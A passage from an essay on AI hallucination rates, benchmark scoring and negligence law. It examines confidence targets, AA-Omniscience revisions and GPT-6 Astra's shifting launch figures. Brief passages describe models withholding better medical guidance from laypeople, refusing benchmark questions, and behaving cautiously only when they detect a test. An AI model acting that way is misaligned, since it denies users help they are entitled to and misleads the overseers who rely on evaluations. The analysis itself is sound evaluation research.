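The incentive also depends on people claiming compensation. A $2,000 loss is often too small to justify a lawsuit, and a client may never learn that a hallucination caused it. If a share s of the losses led to compensation, the second model would save the provider $5 × s per answer, so it would be worth adding only if s were above 10%. Below that, a provider that cared only about its own costs would leave the second model out even under strict liability, but a regulator or a large customer could require it.

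## Confidence targets: building the cost of a wrong answer into the test

The provider of a legal research tool decides once whether to add a safeguard, but a language model can answer or abstain on every question. On most benchmarks, guessing scores better than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the deduction for wrong answers to match that threshold. If the deduction reflects the harm a wrong answer does, the scoring takes account of the same factors as the Hand formula.

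### Why training produces some errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns statistical patterns from a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage will generally produce errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to sort statements, by checking how probable each one is under the model. Writing errors are therefore unavoidable whenever sorting errors are. Under the paper's assumptions, the share of false statements the model writes is at least roughly twice the share of statements it would sort wrongly.

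Unlike spelling, birthdays and the histories of most private people follow no pattern, so a model has to have seen these facts to know them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it gave three different dates, all wrong.

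The proof concerns models straight after pretraining. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. This weakens part of the evidence that helped OpenAI in *Walters*, namely that all the major models hallucinate. A developer cannot build a model that can answer every question, but it has a good deal of influence over how the model responds when it can't.

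### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers adjust their models further and judge progress largely by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. A test that counts only right answers ranks the guesser first, by 64 to 60, although the guesser gave 36 false answers and the other model gave none. Adding a separate hallucination test does little to change this as long as the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a programming test.

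OpenAI's evidence of care in *Walters* included its high benchmark rankings. If those benchmarks gave no credit for declining to answer, a model could have ranked high partly by guessing more often, which would suggest less care.

### The scoring rule

Under the proposal, each question comes with a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If q is the model's chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

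q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, this is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. Abstaining always earns zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

A target of 90% sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point on average by answering (0.95 − 0.05 × 9), but one that is 80% likely to be right loses a point (0.8 − 0.2 × 9). A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 75% gives a penalty of 3. The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which is an error. A target of zero gives no penalty, as in ordinary scoring.

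Student exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar deductions. The newer part of the proposal is to state the target in the question. If a benchmark penalises wrong answers without specifying the penalty, a model that often abstains will do better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains will do better under others. If the question includes the target, a single model could in principle do best at every target by abstaining more as the target rises.

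### From points to reasonable care

In a real use of the model, a right answer has some value to the user, V, and a wrong one does harm, L. Answering is worthwhile if q × V is greater than (1 − q) × L, which means that

q > L/(L + V)

The right-hand side is the break-even target. Putting it into the penalty formula gives a penalty of L/V, which is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. A penalty of 1 means the harm and benefit are equal, and a penalty of 9 means a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good.

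This is the Hand formula applied to a single answer. Abstaining is the precaution. Its burden is the expected value of the right answer the user may lose (q × V), and the expected harm it prevents is (1 − q) × L.

The target depends heavily on the user, as the figures assumed for legal research tools show. A good answer was assumed to save a lawyer about $30 of time, and an uncaught error to cost $2,000. If lawyers catch 95% of errors, a wrong answer costs $100 on average, so the penalty is 3.3 and the target is 77%. If people without lawyers catch only half of the errors, and a right answer is worth the same to them, a wrong answer costs $1,000 on average and the target rises to 97%. A tool that is 90% likely to be right about a rule of procedure could then reasonably answer the lawyer but should send the other user to a court's help desk.

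A claimant could ask a developer which penalty it used when it trained and tested its model. A developer that sold a chatbot for medical advice and used a penalty of 1 would have to explain why it treated giving a wrong dose as no worse than withholding a correct one. Choosing a sensible penalty would not prove care, because the model's answers might not reflect it.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

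About two months after the paper by Kalai and colleagues appeared, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adopted part of its proposal, citing the paper and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. It tells each model to answer only if it is confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it gives no numerical target.

With that penalty, two very different models get almost the same score on the current version, v1.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68.4% of the questions correctly and about 22.1% wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gives wrong answers to 4% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis lists. Its accuracy is reportedly 48.3%, which would mean wrong answers to about 2.2% of all questions. The table shows both models' scores under other penalties, assuming their answers stay the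 same.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 68.4 | 48.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| 75% | 3 | 2.1 | 41.7 |
| 90% | 9 | −130.5 | 28.5 |
| 99% | 99 | −2,119.5 | −169.5 |

A model that abstained on every question would score zero in every row. Fable 5.1 drops below zero once the target passes 76%, because 76% of the answers it gives are right (68.4 of 90.5, leaving out partly right ones). Argon's answers are right 96% of the time, so it stays above zero until the target reaches 96%. The ranking at a 90% target doesn't depend on Argon's exact accuracy, because with a hallucination rate of 4% it would score above zero as long as it got at least 30% of the questions right.

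An upgrade can look neutral for the same reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 had the same score as its predecessor, Fable 5, on the benchmark's earlier version. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4%, but it also answered about 23.8% wrongly, up from 22.0%. At a penalty of 9, the newer model scores about 14 points lower. A business that used Fable 5 for questions where mistakes are expensive, and upgraded because the published scores were the same, would have made its service slightly worse.

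These results don't prove that Fable 5.1 is unsuited to high-stakes questions, because the benchmark's instructions didn't mention a penalty of 9. If they had, and Fable 5.1 had responded by withholding 20 of its 22 wrong answers along with 15 right ones, it would have scored 34.5 and beaten Argon. The re-scoring measures how the models behave under the benchmark's own instructions, and doesn't establish whether the scores are reliable enough for a court.

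### Models that ignore the penalty

Experiments with older models suggest that stating a penalty changes their answers very little. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. They told the models that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 90% right loses about 9 points per question on average.

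One possible explanation is that the models could not identify which of their answers were doubtful. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by asking ten models both to decide whether to answer and to state their confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the stated confidence was much too high. GPT-4.1 mini's confidence, for example, averaged 91% and typically differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points.

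The models' choices about whether to answer also did not follow their stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, only 12% of the choices DeepSeek-V3.2 made in its reasoning mode were the ones its stated confidence implied. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then used a fixed rule, instead of the models' own judgment, to decide when to abstain. They kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the break-even target, and counted it as an abstention otherwise. Scores improved for all ten models, some by a lot. GPT-5 nano rose from −0.69 to just below zero, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. A deployer can add such a rule in a few lines of code, so the burden is almost entirely the right answers it blocks. But all ten scores were still below zero, so at these penalties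 a program that never answered would have outscored every model. How well the rule works is limited by the accuracy of the models' stated confidence.

### Training a model to follow a target

Training with penalties works better than announcing them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. The table shows the results for three of these copies. The shares of right answers in the first and last rows are calculated from the paper's other figures.

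| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers per hundred and one right one. That trade is worth making for almost any use, and a developer that didn't make it would need a good reason. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers but also nearly 25 right ones, or about seven for each error avoided. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a right one does good. Too high a penalty can also make a model useless. In an experiment with logic puzzles, a copy trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything.

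Developers would rather not maintain a separate model for every level of risk, but an earlier attempt to train one model to follow any stated target had failed. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried something similar, their model reacted only weakly to the penalty stated in the question. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the earlier failure largely to how a common training method rescales rewards. The method has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones end up at +1 and the wrong ones at −1, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9, so the model has almost nothing from which to learn the size of the penalty.

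He and his colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on, so that enormous penalties would not outweigh the rest. By the end, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, which leaves the break-even point at t.

As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller of the two resulting models went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% target.

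The results were worst on questions of factual recall. For each benchmark, He and colleagues averaged how far accuracy fell below the target across ten targets from 0% to 90%. Their larger model had an average shortfall of zero on school mathematics, 21 percentage points on AA-Omniscience and 37 on a version of SimpleQA. A model that was wrong every time would have a shortfall of 45. The training made the model abstain more on both factual tests, which reduced its losses, but many of its remaining answers were wrong. These models are much smaller than Fable 5.1 or Argon, and a larger model might be better at abstaining when its answer would be wrong.

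Claims about people and events, as in *Walters* and *Starbuck*, depend more on factual recall than on mathematics. A deployer that sets a 90% target should therefore not assume that 90% of answers will be right. It can test this by asking the model questions from its own field, with known answers, at several targets and comparing the accuracy at each one. Kalai and colleagues suggest this kind of audit.

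### Who sets the target

V and L differ between users, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a benchmark cannot match its penalty to the harm in every application. They argue that the target can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the question states it, because the same known rule then applies to every model. That works for a benchmark, but a court has to decide which target was reasonable for the defendant's product.

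A benchmark could help by publishing scores at several targets, as in the table for Fable 5.1 and Argon, so that a deployer can use the row closest to its own case. This would also suggest making the developer responsible for supplying a model that follows a target and the deployer responsible for choosing the target, since an airline or a hospital knows far better than the developer how much a mistake would harm its customers or patients. One deployer may need several targets, as an airline would for questions about lounges and questions about refunds.

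Letting users choose the target is reasonable only when they bear the loss themselves. A journalist who gains $10 of time from a correct summary and loses $10 by relying on a wrong one would choose a target of 50%. If the wrong summary falsely accuses a named person of embezzlement, and the accusation costs that person $10,000, the break-even target is 99.9%. Negligence law counts harm to others where the defendant owes them a duty, so a developer would have grounds to set a minimum target for accusations of crime and prevent users from lowering it.

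### Harm from unanswered questions

The scoring rule gives zero for an abstention, as if asking had left the user no worse off. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem this creates. In their first results, a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions, scores harm from what a model leaves out separately from harm from what it gets wrong. Models gave better guidance when a question seemed to come from a doctor than when a layperson asked the same thing. Lack of knowledge does not explain the difference, since the models could evidently produce the better guidance. Lowering a confidence target might not fix this withholding, but a court assessing a medical chatbot should still count the harm.

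The formula can include it. If going without an answer costs the user A, answering is worthwhile when

q > (L − A)/(L + V)

Suppose a right answer is worth $100 to a patient and a wrong one costs $900. If the patient can easily call a pharmacist, A, the value of not answering, is close to zero and the confidence target is 90%. If nobody else is available and doing nothing would cost $400, the target falls to 50%. A chatbot that is 70% confident would therefore be careful to refuse when the patient can call a pharmacist, but refusing would be careless when the patient has no one else to ask.

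Counting the harm from unanswered questions can also change which model comes out ahead. At a penalty of 9, Argon leads Fable 5.1 until an unanswered question does about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. At a penalty of 1, almost any harm from an unanswered question puts Fable 5.1 ahead, because it leaves only about 10% of the questions without a right or wrong answer, compared with about half for Argon.

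A model also has options between a full answer and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a birthday could reply "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. They want a model to give the most useful response that meets the target. A chatbot that is 60% sure of a dose, but 99% sure that the patient should not take two doses at once, can give the warning and leave out the number. AA-Omniscience scores an accurate but insufficiently detailed answer as zero, the same as an abstention. A developer that taught its model to reply this way would therefore gain nothing in the net score.

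## AA-Omniscience and GPT-6 Astra: whether benchmarks are stable enough

A hallucination rate can serve as a legal standard only if the same figure means the same thing from year to year. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual recall, and the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Argon reportedly fell from 15.1% to 4.3%. Artificial Analysis now lists it as 4%. If a hospital's contract had required a rate below 10%, Argon would have gone from failing to passing even if Google had not changed the model.

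### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues published the first version of AA-Omniscience in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, and people only reviewed them. The agent also revised or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. For example, many cases would correctly answer "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so the agent changed the question to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

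Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. The agent tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough, so the scores depend partly on which models existed at the time. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 on its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. These figures are weak evidence of how often GPT-5 misled ordinary users, who mostly ask easier questions.

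A grader model marks each answer as correct, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader should mark "25" as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and a reply saying the model isn't certain as not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, so a partly right answer lowers it slightly and a wrong one raises it.

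### Three graders within a year

Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did. Artificial Analysis later switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the effect of that month's changes as small, since most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks.

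A small change in the index can hide a large change in the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the hallucination rate a weight of only 5% in the current index. At that weight, a fall of 10.8 percentage points, like Argon's, would raise the index by about half a point.

A new grader is most likely to matter at the line between "wrong" and "partly right". Suppose a model gets 1,500 of 3,000 questions right and 150 wrong, and its other 1,350 replies are partly right or abstentions. Its hallucination rate is 10%. If a more lenient grader moves 50 of the wrong answers to "partly right", the rate falls to 6.7%, though the model's answers and accuracy haven't changed.

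An expert witness could measure this effect with little work by having both graders score the same stored answers and asking people to check those scored differently. The check would also help with a likely objection in court, that an OpenAI model now grades OpenAI's own models. Comparing a short answer with a reference answer leaves only a little room for favouritism.

### What version 1.1 changed

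Version 1.1, introduced in October, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed 600 questions it had published, along with saturated questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models' net scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new set of questions, not to a decline in the models.

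Removing easy questions affects some measures far more than others. The table shows a hypothetical model's results before and after an evaluator removes 2,400 questions that the model had answered correctly.

| | 6,000 questions | 3,600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Wrong | 600 | 600 |
| Declined | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Net score | 50 | 17 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 17% |
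| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 14% | 33% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 25% |

The net score falls by two thirds and the error rate among attempted answers more than doubles, although the model's answers have not changed. The bottom row, AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, stays the same because it excludes questions the model got right. This stability is an advantage of a definition that otherwise seems odd.

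It also means the loss of easy questions can't explain Argon's fall, unless Argon had been getting them wrong. The August change of grader probably can't explain it either, because Google appears to have released Argon later. That leaves the new questions and the corrected ones as possible explanations.

Errors in a benchmark distort the scores of careful models most. If a reference answer is false, the grader counts a truthful answer as a hallucination. Suppose 2% of 6,000 questions, or 120, have false reference answers, and a model answers all of these truthfully. If the grader marks half of the model's 6,000 answers as correct, the 120 mistakes add four percentage points to its hallucination rate. That would barely matter if the rate were 70%, but it could account for half of a rate of 8%. Such mistakes could explain all of Argon's fall only if about 5% of the original questions were faulty,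 assuming that Argon got around half of all the questions right. A count of the corrected questions would show whether this is plausible.

The results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed much less. Its hallucination rate was about 73% in September, on version 1, and about 70% on version 1.1. Its net score rose from 43 to 46, while most models' scores fell. Because the revision changed models' scores by different amounts and in different directions, nobody can convert an old score into a new one by adding or subtracting a fixed number.

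### Sampling error

Any fixed set of questions is a sample of all the questions that the evaluator could have written. For a rate p measured on n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A rate of 10% measured on 6,000 questions has a margin of 0.8 percentage points, and on 3,000 questions the margin is 1.1 points.

For AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, however, n is only the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it shrinks the more questions a model gets right. If Argon got 48.3% of the 3,000 questions right, as reported, n is about 1,550 and its 4.3% hallucination rate has a margin of error of 1.0 point. For Fable 5.1, n is only about 950, so its 70% rate has a margin of 2.9 points.

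Given these margins, chance could account for Fable 5.1's change between the two versions, but Argon's change is much too large for chance to explain.

A lawsuit over medical advice would need the results for health questions alone. If those make up a sixth of the benchmark and a model misses half of them, its hallucination rate is based on 250 questions. If the measured rate were 10%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

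Running the test again does not reduce this uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues ran the full test ten times on a sample of models and found that the net scores had a standard deviation below 0.005, apparently half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100. Repeated runs on the same questions therefore give nearly the same score, but a different set of equally good questions could still give a different one. The formula also doesn't cover errors from faulty reference answers or a biased grader, and adding more questions of the same kind won't remove those errors.

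### GPT-6 Astra's launch figures

Artificial Analysis announced and explained its revisions, but OpenAI's revisions to its figures for GPT-6 Astra were harder to follow. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's post announcing the model on 3 September 2026, has a table of results on an "internal hallucination benchmark" for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the post to trace how the results changed.

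| US Eastern time | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2.23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5.20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and then republished it with different figures. It said the withdrawal was unrelated to the benchmarks. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimate of how the available model performs.

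Noise of a few percentage points matters little for a score of 60%, but here it is as large as the rate itself. Under the Hand formula, the expected harm at 4.2% is about twice that at 2%, so a precaution may be justified at the higher rate but not at the lower one.

The number of questions determines whether chance could produce a gap of 2.2 points. With two separate samples, the gap would fall within the 95% margin only if each had fewer than about 475 questions. Outsiders can't check how many questions were used. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the model's safety documentation gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

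Random noise is a poor explanation in any case, because the rates for both models fell together and returned a day later to exactly their earlier values. New test runs would be unlikely to reproduce both figures to the decimal point. OpenAI more likely changed something that affected both models, such as a setting or the grader, or published figures from a different run, and then reversed the decision.

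Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he wasn't surprised, because developers are often still adjusting a model and its test set-up in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a figure. OpenAI already does this elsewhere. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the model, includes a change log. In the entry for 22 September, OpenAI explains that a misconfiguration had affected earlier results on HealthBench, a set of medical tests. The corrected score on the version for clinicians is 64.7, compared with 63.4 in a copy of the launch post.

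A court should hesitate to treat a correction as evidence of carelessness, for the same reason that American courts hesitate to admit evidence of repairs. But a business that chose Astra at 5.20 p.m. because its hallucination rate was 2% could fairly complain if nobody told it that the figure had doubled by the next day.

### Why benchmarks disagree

The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. This figure probably measures misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, though most readers would take it to mean false statements in general. The launch post lists it among its alignment tests, and the accompanying text describes only one evaluation of this kind. OpenAI reports that in that evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which roughly matches the reported fall (12.2 divided by 4.2 is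 2.9). If it is the same test, the 4.2% concerns statements like "I have searched the web" from a model that has no search tool. It would not have helped either side in *Walters*, which concerned a false statement about a person.

Artificial Analysis' results for factual questions look quite different. No OpenAI model is among the three with the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, and the third has a rate of 14%. If Astra is in the ranking, its rate there must be at least 14%, which is more than three times 4.2%.

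OpenAI has published results for its earlier models on a wider range of tests. It reported hallucination rates of 0.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5's reasoning version on LongFact and FActScore, which split long answers into factual claims and check each one. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a harder test, HalluHard, which starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions for each.

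| Test | Model | Web search | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact and FActScore | GPT-5 Thinking | Yes | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| OpenAI's internal benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 4.2% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 38.2% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 53.8% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | GPT-5 (high) | No | 81% |

The lowest and highest figures, about 1% and 81%, both describe versions of GPT-5, and they are compatible. The model could look things up in the test that produced the 1% figure, but had to rely on memory in the other. The 81% figure also excludes questions that GPT-5 answered correctly. It gave wrong answers to 49% of all the questions in that test.

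LongFact and FActScore also use a different unit, since they score individual claims rather than whole answers. A low error rate per claim can mean a much higher rate per answer, because an answer can contain many claims. The same is true of sentences in clinical notes. Summarisation tests such as Vectara's would add another kind of figure.

A defendant could therefore truthfully tell a jury that GPT-5's hallucination rate was 1%, and the claimant could truthfully say it was 81%. Before hearing argument about which test is more relevant, a judge could order both experts to restate their figures in the same unit, such as false answers per 100 questions asked. That would remove some of the disagreement. The rest would come from how hard the questions were and whether the model used search, which the judge can compare with what the injured person was doing.

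### Whether rankings survive

Benchmarks might still be stable enough for comparisons. A negligence claim often depends on whether a safer model or safeguard was available, so a ranking that stays the same when the scores change would be useful even if no single score meant much.

Some rankings do hold. Astra had a lower rate than Sol in every copy of the launch post, and Argon had a lower rate than Fable 5.1 on both versions of AA-Omniscience. The gaps were much less stable. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in one copy and 4.7 times in another. Fable 5.1's was about 5 times Argon's on version 1 and 16 times on version 1.1. This matters because applying the Hand formula requires the size of the improvement as well as its direction.

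Models with closer scores can swap ranks when the test setup changes. On HalluHard with web search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.2 Thinking (30.2% against 38.2%), but without search its rate was higher (60.0% against 53.8%). Each company could claim the more reliable model, so a deployer would need to know whether its own product had search switched on.

One ranking in OpenAI's launch post reversed within hours. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Fable 5.1 first led Sol by 87.8% to 83%. By 5.17 p.m. Fable trailed by 78% to 80.5%, and when Forlini wrote the next day the two were level at 83%. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 41 problems, where each answer is worth 2.4 points, so changes to a few answers were enough to reverse the order.

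The best evidence for stability comes from comparing the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the two sets. (A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on one set perfectly predict those on the other.) This is strong evidence that the benchmark reliably separates good models from poor ones.

It is weaker evidence about models with similar scores, because a wide spread of models makes a high correlation easier to achieve. If the 86 net scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 still leaves a typical error of about 3.3 points in predicting one score from the other:

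25 × √(1 − 0.991²) ≈ 3.3

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. A court could safely conclude that all three are better than a model scoring 20, but not that Opus 5.5 is better than Fable 5.1.

The comparison is also between net scores, which can be nearly identical for models with very different hallucination rates, as with Argon and Fable 5.1.

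### Leaked questions and training to the test

A developer may train a model on a benchmark's questions, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the web. The model then scores better on those questions without becoming more reliable on others. When Artificial Analysis made version 1.1, it removed the 600 public questions in version 1, a tenth of the total, and published a new public set.

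If models had memorised the new public questions, they should score higher on them than on the private ones. On average, they scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions. But Artificial Analysis made this comparison at the launch of version 1.1, when the public set was new and models had almost no chance to learn it. Repeating it after a year, with models trained in the meantime, would be a much better test for leaks. Even the private questions are not fully secret, since the evaluator has to send them to each developer's servers to get an answer.

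Writing fresh questions is another way to deal with leaks. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, out of concern that models had seen the older flaws in training. Astra scored 100% on the original test and 39% on flaws from the previous three months. Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Leaks may not explain much of these drops, because the newer flaws could be harder and OpenAI notes that some may be impossible to exploit fully. Still, Astra stayed ahead of Sol on the newer flaws, which neither could have memorised.

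A change of settings also more than doubled Sol's score, from 5.5% to 11.5%, though OpenAI has given two explanations for the difference. According to a footnote in a Filipino copy of the launch post, OpenAI attributes the lower score to a limit of 300 steps, which paying customers would not face, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. But OpenAI told Forlini that it preferred the lower figure because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers can't buy.

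Developers can improve a score in several ways without seeing the questions. Forlini recalls that Meta was accused in 2025 of publishing results from an internal version of Llama 4 instead of the version it released. Meta denied boosting the scores artificially, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them.

A developer can also run a test several times and keep the best result. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will look about 1.2 points better than the average. OpenAI discloses that its launch scores are the "maximum at any effort", meaning the best result among the levels of reasoning effort it tried. A customer who uses one level for everything should expect somewhat worse results overall.

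Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. OpenAI says in its system card that it measured how often Astra's written reasoning mentions being graded or monitored. AA-Omniscience is open to a simple version of this problem because its instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. A developer could train a model to be cautious when it sees that wording but leave it just as prone to guessing in ordinary conversations. An expert could check for this by asking the same questions in a customer's words, without the instruction. If the hallucination rate rose from 4% to 30%, the published figure would be of little use in a case about ordinary users.

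The temptation to do any of this would grow if a good score protected a developer in court.

### Whether scores predict errors in real use

OpenAI uses a test that is closer to real use than trivia questions are. It collects ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer. A grader then records whether the answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. In the system card, OpenAI states that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was much less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI also warns that the error rates are far higher than in ordinary use, because hallucinations are especially likely in these conversations.

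The comparison between the models also needs caution, because the test uses conversations that an earlier model failed, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models are equally reliable but make different mistakes, and an evaluator retests both on 1,000 questions that the older model got wrong. The older model might get 700 wrong again and the newer one only 200, so the newer model would look 3.5 times better despite being no more reliable. OpenAI makes a similar point about its tests of attempts to bypass a model's safety training, where it expected older models to do worse because the attacks were designed to beat them. If Sol was among the models whose errors users reported, part of Astra's lead could have the same cause.

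Users also report only the errors they notice. Many errors that end in lawsuits are ones the user believed, so this test leaves out some of the most important cases.

A random sample of ordinary conversations would avoid both problems. A developer could draw 2,000 of them, have both models answer them, and pay experts to check the answers against reliable sources. If the true error rate were 5%, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. By doing this for several models, the developer could also see whether those that do well on AA-Omniscience make fewer mistakes with real users. A strong relationship would justify using the benchmark as a cheap substitute for the audit.

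OpenAI has looked for this kind of relationship between its medical benchmarks. It reports that gains on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on older versions of HealthBench did. This is useful evidence about which benchmark to trust, although predicting another test is easier than predicting harm to patients. OpenAI also considers the original HealthBench, which is little more than a year old, nearly too noisy to separate the leading models, so a legal standard tied to it would already be losing its value.

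### What a court could use

American federal courts screen expert evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Among other things, the judge can consider whether the expert's method has a known error rate and standards for applying it. OpenAI's internal benchmark would be difficult to defend on either point without the number of questions and a description of the grading. AA-Omniscience would be easier to defend because Artificial Analysis publishes its method, a sample of its questions and the reasons for its revisions.

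An expert who relies on a hallucination rate should be able to give the court:

- the questions, reference answers and grader, frozen in one version;
- the exact model version and its settings, including search and reasoning effort;
- results for every model compared, from the same questions and the same date;
- a margin of error and the number of questions behind it.

A benchmark's settings can allow a different model to answer some of the questions. When OpenAI tested Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, it used Anthropic's Opus 5 to answer the questions that Fable 5.1's provider refused. Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.1 results "Default Fallback", which seems to refer to a similar arrangement. Someone injured by an answer from Fable 5.1 itself would want to know how many of the test answers came from a substitute.

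The exact model version may be hard to recover later. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of them, and that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable. A claimant should therefore ask the developer early to preserve the version that caused the harm, or at least its stored test answers. Outsiders can also save the date and index version with each score, as the researcher Raschka does with Artificial Analysis' scores, because a change in score may come from the benchmark and not the model.

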